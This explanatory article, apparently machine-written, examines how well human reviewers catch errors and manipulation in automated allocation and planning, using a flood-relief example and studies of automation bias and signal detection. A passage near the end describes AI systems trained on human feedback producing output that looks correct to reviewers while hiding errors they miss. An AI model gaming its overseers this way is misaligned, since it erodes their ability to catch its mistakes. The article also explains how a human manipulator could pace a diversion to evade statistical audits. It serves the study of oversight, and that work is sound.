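# Human review of AI allocation and planning decisions: how well people detect errors and manipulation

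## What is a person doing when they review an automated allocation or plan?

In human review of automated decisions, a person (the *reviewer*) examines what a computer system proposes or does and can accept it, change it or stop it. This is partly a legal duty in the European Union, where Article 14 of the AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. The wider term is *human oversight*. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as one or more people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when its operation or output creates risks. The paper lists detecting inaccurate outputs, judging fairness and spotting malicious manipulation among the tasks of oversight.

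Suppose a flood has cut off part of a country, and a relief agency has 1,000 truckloads of food, water, medicine and fuel to send over the coming week. A program uses population figures, damage reports, road conditions and warehouse stocks to assign every delivery to one of forty districts, with a truck, a route and a departure time. One member of staff must approve the list before the trucks leave.

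The list mixes two kinds of decision. An *allocation decision* assigns limited resources to competing people, places or tasks, such as giving one district thirty deliveries and its neighbour twelve. A *planning decision* chooses actions, routes or timings that must jointly satisfy constraints and serve a goal, such as having truck 14 leave at six, cross the river by the northern bridge and return in time to load medicine for the afternoon. Decisions with the same structure occur well outside disaster relief. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, describes an experiment built around a missile strike planner, who has to match missiles to missions.

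Reviewing such a list differs from checking a single label. A radiologist who checks a program's reading of a head scan has one set of images and one question, whether the patient has a haemorrhage, and correcting the reading leaves other patients' diagnoses unchanged. The relief deliveries compete with one another, because a truckload of water that goes to one district cannot go to another. A delivery that looks harmless on its own line may therefore cause a shortage two pages further down, and to judge it the reviewer has to know where else the truckload could have gone. The constraints also interact. If the reviewer moves truck 14 to an earlier slot, the loading bay may be full, the driver may run out of legal hours, and the medicine run may lose its vehicle.

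Reviewers often have no correct answer to check the plan against, either. Whether a district should have received thirty deliveries or twenty-five depends on how one weighs the number of people against the severity of the damage, and even after the week is over, nobody can see how the other split would have turned out. Some faults appear only across many decisions. Gaube and colleagues give the example of fairness between groups, which overseers monitor over days or weeks because a single decision does not reveal it. Reading every line also takes a long time. At one minute per delivery, a reviewer needs almost seventeen hours.

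### Levels of automation

How much of this work falls to the reviewer depends on what the program does before and after it presents its list. The usual measure is a ten-point scale that goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people control underwater vehicles remotely. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) later built a general model around the scale. For the relief deliveries, the scale runs as follows.

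| Level | What the program does | What remains for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Draws up the whole list by hand |
| 2 | Sets out all the options | Chooses among all of them |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses among, say, three candidate plans |
| 4 | Recommends one plan | Adopts it, amends it or writes another |
| 5 | Dispatches the trucks once the reviewer approves the plan | Gives or withholds approval |
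| 6 | Dispatches the trucks after a set time unless the reviewer objects | Vetoes in time, or lets the plan run |
| 7 | Dispatches the trucks, then always reports | Reads the report and recalls trucks if that is still possible |
| 8 | Dispatches the trucks and reports only on request | Has to know to ask |
| 9 | Dispatches the trucks and reports only when its own rules call for it | Learns what the program passes on |
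| 10 | Dispatches the trucks without any report or means of intervention | Nothing |

Most review takes place in the middle of the scale, where the reviewer's task varies considerably between levels. At level 3, the program filters the options, and the reviewer compares three candidate plans and picks one. This feels like a free choice, but if the filter removed a better fourth plan, the reviewer never sees it, and an error common to all three plans survives whichever one the reviewer picks. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) makes this point, that filtered options and suggested outcomes frame the choice before the human makes it.

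At level 4, the reviewer sees one recommended plan with no alternative. To judge whether the plan is good, the reviewer must work out at least part of an alternative. Checking whether anything in the plan looks odd is much easier, and a reviewer who is short of time will probably do that instead.

At level 5, the recommendation comes with a button that sends the trucks, and the human formally makes the decision. The EDPS argues, however, that the process is in effect automated if the operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it. Its example is a police force in Durham, England, which in 2017 introduced a tool that scored suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers still decided between custody and rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the score.

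At level 6, the system carries out an action unless the reviewer stops it within a set time, called the *veto window*. If the reviewer falls asleep, all 1,000 trucks leave with the errors uncorrected, whereas at level 5 none would leave. For some weapons the window may last only seconds.

A single number for a system's level of automation can mislead, because a designer can automate each stage to a different degree. Parasuraman and colleagues separate four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The relief agency might require a person to approve every dispatch while a model turns satellite images into damage scores that nobody looks at. The reviewer then controls whether each dispatch goes ahead but not the scores that led to it. Parasuraman and colleagues also stress that automation changes what people do, as well as taking over some of their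 work. For example, a planner who only approves lists may never learn the roads, as they would by drawing up the lists by hand.

The level also doesn't determine whether the reviewer can do the job. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions for effective oversight: power to affect the outcome, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A reviewer who can only accept or reject the 1,000 deliveries as a block has little power over one bad delivery, and one who never sees the daily road bulletin lacks sufficient knowledge. Self-control fails when the work is so dull that an ordinary person's mind wanders. A reviewer whose bonus depends on speed may not have the right intentions.

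### Gross mismatches, subtle errors and targeted manipulation

The errors in the relief list differ in where the evidence against them lies.

A *gross mismatch* is an error that a reviewer can see by looking at a single case. For example, a program might put vaccines that must stay cold on an open truck. The plan lists the cargo and vehicle on the same line, so anyone who reads it and knows what vaccines need can see the problem.

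A *subtle error* is unintended and leaves each decision plausible. A reviewer can find it only by checking the sources, the alternatives or many cases together. For example, the program might take its population figures from the last census, although 8,000 people have since fled from one district to a camp in the next. The first district would get the forty deliveries its old population would need, and the second would get its usual twenty. Because no single line looks wrong, the reviewer would have to compare the census with the camp's register, or divide the deliveries by the number of people now living in each place.

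In *targeted manipulation*, someone deliberately changes selected decisions, inputs or explanations to serve a hidden aim, and makes the changes look normal. Suppose an official with access to the damage reports wants twelve truckloads of fuel to reach a depot whose owner will sell them. The official raises the damage scores of two villages near the depot just enough for the program to send the fuel there on its own, and adds a note about blocked roads. These twelve lines look as ordinary as those the census distorted, but the official has considered what the reviewer is likely to check and made sure it will be in order.

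Gaube and colleagues name three preconditions for successful monitoring: the relevant information has to be available, and the person has to notice it and interpret it correctly. The vaccine truck case mainly tests whether the reviewer notices the information. In the census case, the problem is availability, because the camp's register is in another office's files. The fuel diversion also makes interpretation harder, because the false note gives the reviewer an innocent explanation for anything they do notice.

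### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is following an automated output, or failing to question it, when available evidence contradicts it. It produces two kinds of mistakes. In an *error of omission*, a person misses a problem that the system did not flag. For example, the relief program marks risky routes in red but fails to mark a route over a closed bridge, and the reviewer approves it even though the road bulletin on the desk reports the closure. In an *error of commission*, a person follows a wrong recommendation. For example, the program recommends sending ten extra trucks to a district that has supposedly run out of supplies, and the reviewer agrees even though that morning's stock count shows full shelves.

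*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) counts an error as automation bias only if evidence contradicting the system was available. A reviewer who approves a route over a closed bridge has made a mistake, but has not shown bias if nobody had yet reported the closure. The paper would also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload, which moves the blame from the reviewer to whoever set the workload. It distinguishes a weak form of automation bias, in which people do not consult evidence within easy reach, from a strong form, in which they are aware of the evidence and follow the system anyway.

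Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, measured both kinds of error in a simulated flight task. The participants were 80 undergraduates fulfilling a course requirement, not pilots (Skitka, *Automation*, final report to NASA's Ames Research Center). Each student sat alone at a screen, kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges went into the red. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could miss events or give faulty advice, and told them that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The eight trials, each a little over eight minutes long, included 100 events in total. The aid gave correct prompts for 88 of them, stayed silent on six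 and gave a wrong directive on six.

When the aid gave no alert, the students who had it missed 41% of the events, compared with 3% for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong directive, students followed it 65% of the time, although the instruments on the same screen contradicted it. Aviation Today (2000) reported these percentages, and they match the averages in Skitka's report, which are 2.44 misses out of six with the aid, 0.18 without it, and 3.92 wrong directives followed out of six. In one passage Skitka gives the aided group's accuracy on the events without alerts as 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six make it 59%. Only one student resisted all six wrong directives, and 23% of the group followed every one.

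The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it, because they did much better on the 88 events where its prompts were right. An agency may be right to keep the aid based on that total, but the total weights all events equally, and students with the aid did worse only on the twelve events where it was wrong, which are the ones a human reviewer is there to catch.

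Researchers disagree about why people behave like this. Jovchevski and colleagues set out two explanations. People may use the automated cue as a shortcut that saves them the effort of looking for themselves, or they may trust the system more than its reliability warrants. The results of Skitka's questionnaire don't fit either explanation perfectly. The students guessed that the aid's directives were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. As a group, they underrated the aid yet still followed its errors, which favours the shortcut explanation. But students who believed that the aid made them more accurate committed more errors of both kinds, as did those who felt that it relieved them of responsibility (correlations of 0.44 to 0.66).

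All of this evidence comes from monitoring a cockpit display, and it applies only partly to allocation. The students had to steer throughout, and a gauge reset itself after ten seconds, whereas the relief reviewer can stop and think. But the students also had infallible instruments to check against, which the relief reviewer lacks. Professional training does not remove the problem. Aviation Today describes a simulator trial in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of an engine fire. The pilots said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

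### Algorithm aversion, hits and false alarms

People can also rely too little on automation. *Algorithm aversion* is giving an automated recommendation less weight than the same advice from a person, or less than its accuracy deserves. Jovchevski and colleagues describe people who discount, avoid or override an algorithm's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even where it demonstrably outperforms human judgment. After finding the vaccines on an open truck on Monday, the reviewer may spend Tuesday manually rerouting a district that the program had planned well. Sterz and colleagues name overconfidence in one's own abilities as another cause.

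An *override* is any decision by the reviewer to depart from the system's recommendation, rightly or wrongly. A count of overrides therefore cannot distinguish a careful reviewer from one who is averse to the system. That takes two measures from signal detection, the study of picking out real signals from a noisy background. The *hit rate* is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer flags, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of correct decisions that the reviewer flags. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies this approach to people who look for inaccurate and unfair outputs.

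If 20 of the 1,000 deliveries are wrong, a reviewer who flags 15 of them and 49 of the 980 correct ones has a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Both rates are 0% for a reviewer who approves everything and 100% for one who flags everything, but neither reviewer has told wrong deliveries from correct ones. The ability to tell them apart, regardless of how readily the reviewer flags deliveries, is called *sensitivity*. Automation bias tends to lower both rates, and algorithm aversion tends to raise them.

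Skitka and colleagues' results can be put in these terms, with some care. Students with the aid had a hit rate of 59% when it failed to give a prompt, and at most 35% when it gave a wrong directive. The second figure is an upper limit because a student who did not act on a directive may simply have missed the directive. The false alarm rate is harder to recover. Students did not respond correctly to about 6% of the correct prompts, but that figure does not separate slow responses from doubts about the aid.

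## Why are some errors easy to see and others almost invisible?

The hit rate and the false alarm rate come from signal detection theory, which assumes that every delivery on the relief list gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that it is wrong. Most correct deliveries give little, but a few look odd for innocent reasons, such as a long detour around a landslide. Wrong deliveries give more on average, though some look ordinary. A chart of how often each amount of evidence occurs shows two overlapping bell curves, one for correct deliveries and one for wrong ones. The reviewer sets a *threshold* for the amount of evidence and flags every delivery above it.

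Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. Nobody can observe the curves directly, but if they have the same width, the two rates are enough to calculate the distance:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 10% becomes about −1.28. A reviewer who flags 80% of the wrong deliveries and 10% of the correct ones has a d′ of 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1. If the hit rate drops to 30% and the false alarm rate stays at 10%, d′ is −0.52 + 1.28, or about 0.8. At a d′ of zero, the curves coincide and the reviewer does no better than someone flagging deliveries at random.

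The same reviewer could produce both of these results, because d′ depends on the error as well as on the reviewer. Anyone who reads the line can see that vaccines shouldn't travel on an open truck, but almost nothing about an outdated census figure shows that it is wrong. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had falsified some of the ratings. They caught 29% of the false ratings that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four, and they wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. That puts d′ at roughly 0.7, 1.0 and 1.4. Rating videos is not allocation, but the figures show that a d′ of 0.8 is realistic for experts looking for modest errors.

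*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which proposes tests of how well people work with AI, warns that scoring only hits rewards reviewers for being suspicious. The paper also addresses tests with few errors, which often yield a hit rate of 0% or 100% and therefore an infinite z. The usual correction adds half a hit and one error to the count, so catching four errors out of four counts as 4.5 out of 5, or 90%.

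### Why a rational reviewer flags little when errors are rare

The best place for the threshold depends on how common errors are and on what each kind of mistake costs. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, give the standard formula. In the terms of the relief list it reads:

β* = (1 − p) / p × (cost of a needless flag) / (cost of a missed error)

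Here p is the share of deliveries that are wrong, and each cost is the difference between handling a delivery correctly and incorrectly. β* is the minimum strength of evidence that justifies a flag. If β* is 5, the reviewer should flag a delivery only when what they see is at least five times as likely to come from a wrong delivery as from a correct one.

When half of all deliveries are wrong and a missed error and a false alarm are equally bad, β* is 1, and the reviewer should flag any delivery that looks more likely to be wrong than right. When ten in 1,000 are wrong, β* rises to 99. The table shows what a perfectly rational reviewer would then do with the whole list.

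| Cost of a missed error | Flags at d′ = 2.1 | Flags at d′ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as a needless flag | 1.4 true, 0.6 false | None |
| 20 times a needless flag | 6 true, 34 false | 0.4 true, 6 false |
| 50 times a needless flag | 8 true, 82 false | 3 true, 99 false |

When a missed error and a false flag are equally harmful, the reviewer with the lower sensitivity raises no flags. This is the right policy given what they can see, because practically nothing on the list would look suspicious enough to make an error more likely than an innocent explanation. An agency that receives no flags from this reviewer therefore can't conclude that the list is free of errors. It could get more flags by making flagging less burdensome, for instance by letting the reviewer settle a doubt with one phone call, but false flags would increase too.

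Real reviewers also flag less when errors are rare, whether or not they calculate anything. *The message matters*, a study of computer aids for finding cancer, cites estimates that initial breast screening misses 20–40% of cancers. It also cites earlier research that identified rarity as one cause of misses by expert readers. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* pooled 62 results from visual search experiments, in which people look for a target among distractors. The more the frequency of targets differed between conditions, the more people shifted their thresholds for reporting a target, and feedback on their answers increased the shift. Most of the low-prevalence conditions had targets in 2–5% of trials and few went below 1%, so a list with ten errors in 1,000 items is near the bottom of the range these experiments tested.

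The size of the effect matters when using a trial to predict how a reviewer will perform at work. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compared two readings of the same 758 mammography exams, half of which showed cancer. Radiologists flagged 34% of the exams during ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. Radiologists who read them for the study, without AI support, flagged 59%. The study readers caught 84% of the cancers, compared with 64% in screening, but they also flagged 33% of the healthy exams, compared with 4%. By the formula above, d′ was about 1.4 in the study and 2.0 in screening, so the threshold was not the only difference between the two groups. Still, relief reviewers would probably have a higher hit rate on a test list full of planted errors than in their ordinary work.

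### What a reviewer needs in order to check a decision

How much evidence an error leaves depends largely on what the reviewer has to compare. A plan is *feasible* if it breaks none of the constraints, and the reviewer can test this one case at a time, as with the vaccines on the open truck. To check a driver's legal hours, the reviewer gathers the few lines with that driver's name. A single violation shows that the plan is infeasible, so the reviewer doesn't need to compare it with any other plan.

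A plan is *optimal* if no feasible alternative serves the goal better, and this is much harder to establish. A truck can make ten stops in 3,628,800 different orders. The reviewer can add up the length of the proposed route in a minute but can't tell from the total whether a shorter route exists. Finding a shorter one would prove that the plan is not the best, but trying five others without success proves very little. The same holds for allocation, where each truckload of water could have gone to any of thirty-nine other districts.

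To detect unfairness, a reviewer needs to see many cases and also needs a standard of fairness. Suppose two districts must share thirty deliveries. The first has 20,000 people and 500 damaged homes, and the second has 10,000 people and 1,000 damaged homes. If deliveries are proportional to population, the first district should get twenty and the second ten. If they are proportional to damage, the first should get ten and the second twenty. Langer and colleagues argue that people can't reliably detect unfairness until someone has chosen such a standard, because without one nobody can tell hits from false alarms.

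Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026), in *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, split the detection of bias into two steps. An observer first works out what the just decision would have been and then, if the actual decision differs, considers why. The second step often fails because the observer has nothing to compare the decision with. For example, someone who sees a civil servant being unfriendly to an immigrant may not know how that civil servant treats everyone else.

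Their experiments tested how well people spot unjust decisions when the standard is clear. Participants learned that employees whose three scores averaged above 3.5 deserved a pay raise, and practised until they predicted 18 out of 20 decisions correctly. They then judged 256 decisions by a panel of supervisors, a quarter of them unjust, and flagged those that looked biased. All the employees had scores close to the cut-off. In the first study, with 247 participants, the average d′ was about 1.7, which corresponds to flagging roughly 75% of the unjust decisions and 16% of the just ones. This is a respectable result for close calls, but the participants knew the rule and saw all three scores, and the relief reviewer seldom has either advantage.

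Participants also flagged denied raises more readily than granted ones, whether or not the employee deserved the raise. Across the first three studies, harm to the employee greatly affected how readily participants flagged a decision (their threshold) but only slightly affected how well they distinguished wrong decisions from right ones (their sensitivity). A relief reviewer with the same tendency would be quicker to question an allocation that gave a district too little than one that gave it too much, even though, in a fixed budget, giving one district too much leaves another with too little.

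Some errors leave no trace in the material under review, so more care or a lower threshold won't help reviewers find them. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for SNAP, the American food assistance programme. An AI system flagged errors in benefit payments and people corrected them, but the AI could not detect some types of error. When it caught 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions met the target for payment accuracy, and when it caught 100% of them, only 21 did. Adding ordinary human review of the unflagged cases raised these figures to 25 and 27, because the reviewers could find errors that the AI could not. These results rest on assumptions rather than observations of real caseworkers, but they show why a second source of information, such as the camp's register for the relief list, can help more than a closer look at the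 first.

### Ten manipulated deliveries among 1,000

Suppose the official who diverts fuel has changed ten of the 1,000 deliveries. The agency has no time to check them all, so it carefully checks 50 chosen at random. Each manipulated delivery has a 5% chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the sample misses all ten is about 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. The sample therefore contains at least one manipulated delivery about 40% of the time.

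Even if the sample contains a manipulated delivery, the reviewer still has to recognise it. With a hit rate of 30%, the chance that a given manipulated delivery is both sampled and flagged falls to 1.5%, and the chance of catching at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.985¹⁰, or about 14%. If the false alarm rate is 10%, the reviewer will also flag about five of the correct deliveries in the sample. The agency would have to draw about 260 deliveries for a 95% chance that the sample contains a manipulated one, and about 860 for a 95% chance that the reviewer catches one.

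At that point the agency might as well review the whole list. The reviewer would then flag about three of the ten manipulated deliveries, along with about 99 of the 990 correct ones. The chance of at least one true flag is now 97%, but only about three of the 102 flags are right, and the agency can't tell which. If each flag takes an hour to investigate, the agency spends about 34 hours for every manipulated delivery it finds. An investigator who finds nothing in the first twenty may reasonably stop.

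A more sensitive reviewer would still raise mostly false flags. If the reviewer catches 80% of the errors and still wrongly flags 10% of the correct deliveries, the list yields eight true flags and the same 99 false ones. Because correct deliveries far outnumber errors, the false alarm rate largely determines how useful a flag is. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from a European society for medical imaging informatics, gives a similar example from hospitals. An algorithm for finding blood clots in the lungs detects 94% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the patients without one. Where 3% of patients have a clot, 63% of its flags are false.

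These calculations assume that the reviewer's chance of catching one manipulated delivery is independent of the chance of catching another. That assumption is doubtful when the same manipulator changed them all. If all ten carry the same convincing note about blocked roads, a reviewer who believes it once will believe it every time, and the chance of catching at least one in a full review may be closer to 30% than to 97%. The shared note can also help the agency, because catching one manipulated delivery would expose the other nine.

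### Comparing totals

Reviewers can check totals as well as individual lines. If someone keeps steering deliveries towards one place, the totals may show it even though every line looks normal.

In the simplest case, only two districts receive deliveries, both are equally eligible, and the program assigns each of the 1,000 deliveries to one or the other at random with equal probability. Each district should get about 500, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 15.8. If someone shifts 40 deliveries so that one district gets 540, its total is about 2.5 standard deviations above the expected number. Chance alone produces a gap at least that large, in either direction, in only about one list in eighty. A shift of ten is only about 0.6 standard deviations, and chance produces a gap at least that large more than half the time. So the ten manipulated deliveries that were hard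 to find line by line can't be detected from the totals either.

More data makes a repeated shift easier to see, because the shift adds up week by week while chance variation grows only with the square root of the number of deliveries. If the official diverts ten deliveries every week, the total reaches a z of 2 after ten weeks, by which time a hundred deliveries have gone to the wrong place.

Testing many totals creates false alarms. An agency that made forty independent comparisons of this kind would have a nearly 40% chance of finding at least one gap of 40 or more, even if nobody had altered the list. It would need either a stricter limit or another way to check the districts that stand out.

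The test depends on the assignments being independent. Suppose the program sends trucks in convoys of ten, and each convoy goes to one district or the other. There are then only a hundred independent assignments, so the standard deviation rises from 16 to 50 deliveries, and a shift of 40 has a z of 0.8. If the program instead evens out the totals as it goes, they would vary so little by chance that even a shift of ten would look strange. Real planning programs don't assign deliveries at random, so an auditor would have to estimate the normal variation from past lists that they had reason to trust.

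The comparison also depends on knowing the fair share. If one district really has 54% of the need, then 540 deliveries is the right number and 500 would be the anomaly. This is a serious weakness when, as in the fuel example, an official falsifies the damage scores and leaves the assignments to the program. An auditor who calculated the fair share from those scores would get the same inflated figure as the program and find nothing wrong. The comparison works only if the auditor's estimate of need comes from a source the official can't alter.

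### How much does a reviewer add to a more accurate system?

When a reviewer is less accurate than the program, following the program's decisions makes the review pointless, and overriding them usually makes the outcome worse. Douer and Meyer built their responsibility quantification model to measure how much of the outcome such a reviewer determines.

The model uses *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Let Y be what the system recommends and X what the human does. The human's share of responsibility is:

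Responsibility = H(X | Y) / H(X)

The share is the fraction of the uncertainty about what the human will do that remains once one knows the system's recommendation. It is 0% if the human always follows the system and 100% if the human's actions have no connection with the recommendation.

Suppose a program recommends sending half of the proposed deliveries and holding back the other half, and the reviewer reverses 10% of each kind of recommendation. For someone who doesn't know the recommendation, whether a delivery goes out is as uncertain as a coin toss, or one bit. Knowing the recommendation reduces the uncertainty to 0.47 bits, so the reviewer's share is 47%. If the reviewer reverses only 1% of each kind, the share falls to 8%.

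Douer and Meyer applied the model to a schematic weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves an operator to decide whether to fire. They assumed the operator is rational, knows how accurate the system is, shares its designers' priorities and has separate information about each object. When the system's d′ was more than twice the operator's, the operator's share fell below 20%, and at three times it was close to zero. When both were equally good, the share was 40–60%. It was higher, 60–80%, when both were equally poor, because a poor system gives the operator little reason to defer. A large difference in priorities also raised the operator's share, since a recommendation based on other priorities is less useful even if the system is better at telling targets from non-targets.

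The share is low because a rational operator uses two thresholds, needing little further evidence to fire when the system reports a target and a great deal when it reports none. On the relief list, every delivery comes with the program's recommendation to send it, so a reviewer who trusts the program will demand strong evidence before objecting to any line. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a related point about analysts who work with AI. A recommendation changes how much evidence they consider sufficient, and two ways of presenting AI advice can lead to equal overall performance but different kinds of error.

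*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) describes two experiments in which people departed from the rational pattern. In the first, 60 students in Tel Aviv played quality inspectors who judged from a rectangle's length whether a product was defective. Forty per cent of the products were defective. A red or green light showed an automated classifier's verdict, and the students learned after each decision whether they had been right.

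| Student's d′ | System's d′ | Best share for the student | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 69% | 77% |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |

The model predicted three of the four cases fairly well, but not the case of students with poor information and a good system. They should have left almost everything to the light but kept nearly half of the influence for themselves. Together, student and system reached a d′ of 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the system alone, so these students would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light. A second experiment with 30 students repeated the result, with the students' share of the influence measured at 43%. Douer and Meyer attribute this to people overestimating their own ability. Skitka's students made the opposite error in the simulated cockpit, where they followed directives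 that their own instruments contradicted.

The responsibility score measures how much a reviewer influences decisions, not whether that influence helps. A reviewer who decided every delivery by tossing a coin would score 100%. A reviewer with a low score can still be useful, because the score is an average over all cases and an agency may employ a reviewer for the sake of a few. Someone who approves 990 deliveries without comment and stops the ten that would have sent fuel to a thief adds a great deal but would score low.

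Whether a reviewer can do this depends on having information separate from the system's. Douer and Meyer conclude that people contribute substantially only where they have something the system lacks, such as their own sources or better judgment about what to do. A relief reviewer who reads the same damage scores as the program will tend to make the same mistakes. One who phones the district each morning may be far more accurate than the program on the few deliveries where the scores are false, even if less accurate on most of the others.

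### Fatigue, learning and adversaries who adapt

All of these calculations assume that the reviewer's d′ is fixed, but in practice it may be lower at the end of a shift. People who watch for rare events detect fewer of them as time passes, a pattern psychologists call *vigilance decrement*. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that the hit rate can fall either because sensitivity is falling, in which case false alarms should become more frequent, or because the reviewer is becoming more reluctant to flag, in which case they should become rarer. The distinction matters to an agency because a rest might restore sensitivity, while a reluctant reviewer might need different instructions. But in many such experiments false alarms are close to zero from the start, so the data can't separate the two causes.

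Performance can decline quickly during monitoring. In one task that Skinner and Giesbrecht describe, people watch a stream of images and respond when one stays on the screen for 1,120 milliseconds instead of the usual 800. Their performance drops within three minutes. Reading a delivery list is more varied, and the reviewer can take a break, so the three-minute figure won't carry over. Still, a reviewer's hit rate on the first fifty deliveries is a poor guide to their hit rate on the last fifty of a seventeen-hour review.

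Learning also changes d′. Douer and Meyer gave their students fifty practice decisions with each system before the fifty that counted, so that the students would have finished learning but not yet be tired. Immediate feedback let the students find out how good they and the system were. The relief reviewer rarely learns which approvals were mistakes, and so can't easily judge how far to trust the program or themselves.

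The weapon model leaves out time. It gives the same score to an operator who must approve each shot (level 5 on the ten-point scale) and one who must intervene to stop it (level 6), however short the veto window is.

An adversary undermines the calculations more directly, because the calculations assume that errors are random. The official who wants 40 truckloads of fuel can look up the same formulas as the auditor. In the two-district example, taking all 40 in one week gives a z of 2.5, while taking ten a week for four weeks gives 0.6 each week and only about 1.3 when the auditor combines the four weeks. The official can also learn which explanations reviewers accept and reuse them. For such deliveries, the relevant d′ is the one for errors designed to get past this particular reviewer, and a test with accidental errors would overstate it.

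Something similar can happen without bad intent. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training AI systems that carry out research on human feedback optimises their output to appear correct to human judges, and that the remaining errors are likely to be ones that human review won't catch. If the relief agency retrained its program each month on the plans that reviewers had approved, it would reward plans that look right to reviewers, even when they are wrong. The two bell curves would move closer together, and a d′ measured before the retraining would no longer describe how well reviewers can tell good plans from bad ones.

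## How often do reviewers catch a wrong recommendation?

Measuring a catch rate requires giving people a recommendation known to be bad and counting how many reject it. Few experiments have done this with plans, and one of the most detailed is more than thirty years old. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to reroute aircraft around bad weather with a computer's help. The pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown commercially for an average of 9,300 hours.

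Ten of the pilots drew their own routes on a map, and the program calculated the fuel, arrival times and best altitudes. Another ten could also ask the program for the shortest route that kept turbulence and rain below limits they chose. For the remaining ten, the program proposed a route as soon as each case appeared, and they could accept it, ask for another or draw their own. This last arrangement is level 4 on the ten-point scale.

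In the relevant case, an aircraft had just left Cheyenne for San Antonio. There were scattered thunderstorms across its path, some reaching 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. The program proposed an eastern route between two severe storms. It treated the weather forecast as certain, but summer storms in Texas are volatile. The two storms could have merged before the aircraft arrived, so a detour to the west was the better choice.

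When the program proposed the eastern route, a bad plan, six of the ten professional pilots rejected it and four accepted it. Three of the ten who could ask for routes also chose it, as did one of the ten who drew their own. With only ten pilots in each group, the true rejection rate for the proposed route could plausibly be between about 26% and 88%, and a gap as large as the one between four pilots and one would arise by chance about three times in ten. Some of the people who approve a bad plan would also have come up with it themselves, as the pilot who drew the eastern route did.

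The pilots who accepted the proposal had given it some thought. Nine of the ten who received a proposal worked out at least two quite different routes in detail, compared with five of the ten who drew their own route. Several plotted the western detour, saw moderate turbulence forecast for the last third of the flight, and went back to the program's route for that reason alone. They don't seem to have considered whether the storms beside the eastern route might be worse than forecast. One pilot who took the eastern route said afterwards that he preferred the western one.

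Layton and colleagues therefore call "overreliance" a shallow label, and look for the cause in what each version of the program led pilots to examine. In an earlier case in the same experiment, pilots who drew their own route had to choose it one leg at a time, so they zoomed in on the turn near a storm, saw how close the route came and began to wonder about the forecast. Six of the ten chose a route farther from the storm. Those who received a complete route mostly looked at it on the national map, where it seemed fine, and 18 of 20 took it. The program's route was reasonable that time, but the same habit of looking from a distance misled pilots in the Texas case.

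Taking the program away would have caused other errors. In another case, four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes flew south into headwinds, which added about eight minutes and 3% to fuel use. Three of those four had never opened the wind map. Of the 20 pilots with more help from the program, 19 took the better northern route. Over Texas, one pilot working alone drew a detour that used 24% more fuel than the sensible one.

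### Missiles, shooters and targets

Two military experiments come closer to allocation. In *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004), Mary Cummings studied operators who redirect missiles in flight. When a new target appears, the operator has to choose which of 8 to 16 missiles to send to it, and the chosen missile no longer reaches its original target. One display ranked the candidates and recommended a missile, while the other only filtered the list. Cummings found evidence of automation bias when the aid recommended a single course of action. A recommendation lets the operator skip comparing the missiles, which a filtered list still requires.

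Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, had 18 people pair military units with enemy targets. One display only organised the relevant information, and others also recommended pairings. The researchers also varied how often the automation was right. When the more reliable automation failed, accuracy fell more with the displays that recommended pairings than with the one that only organised information. When the less reliable automation failed, accuracy fell with both types of display. The sample was small, but the finding fits a wider pattern. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) report in *What is Human in Judgment?* that a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera consistently found more automation bias among people whose aid was always highly accurate than among people whose aid varied in accuracy.

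### Why a better program can get a worse review

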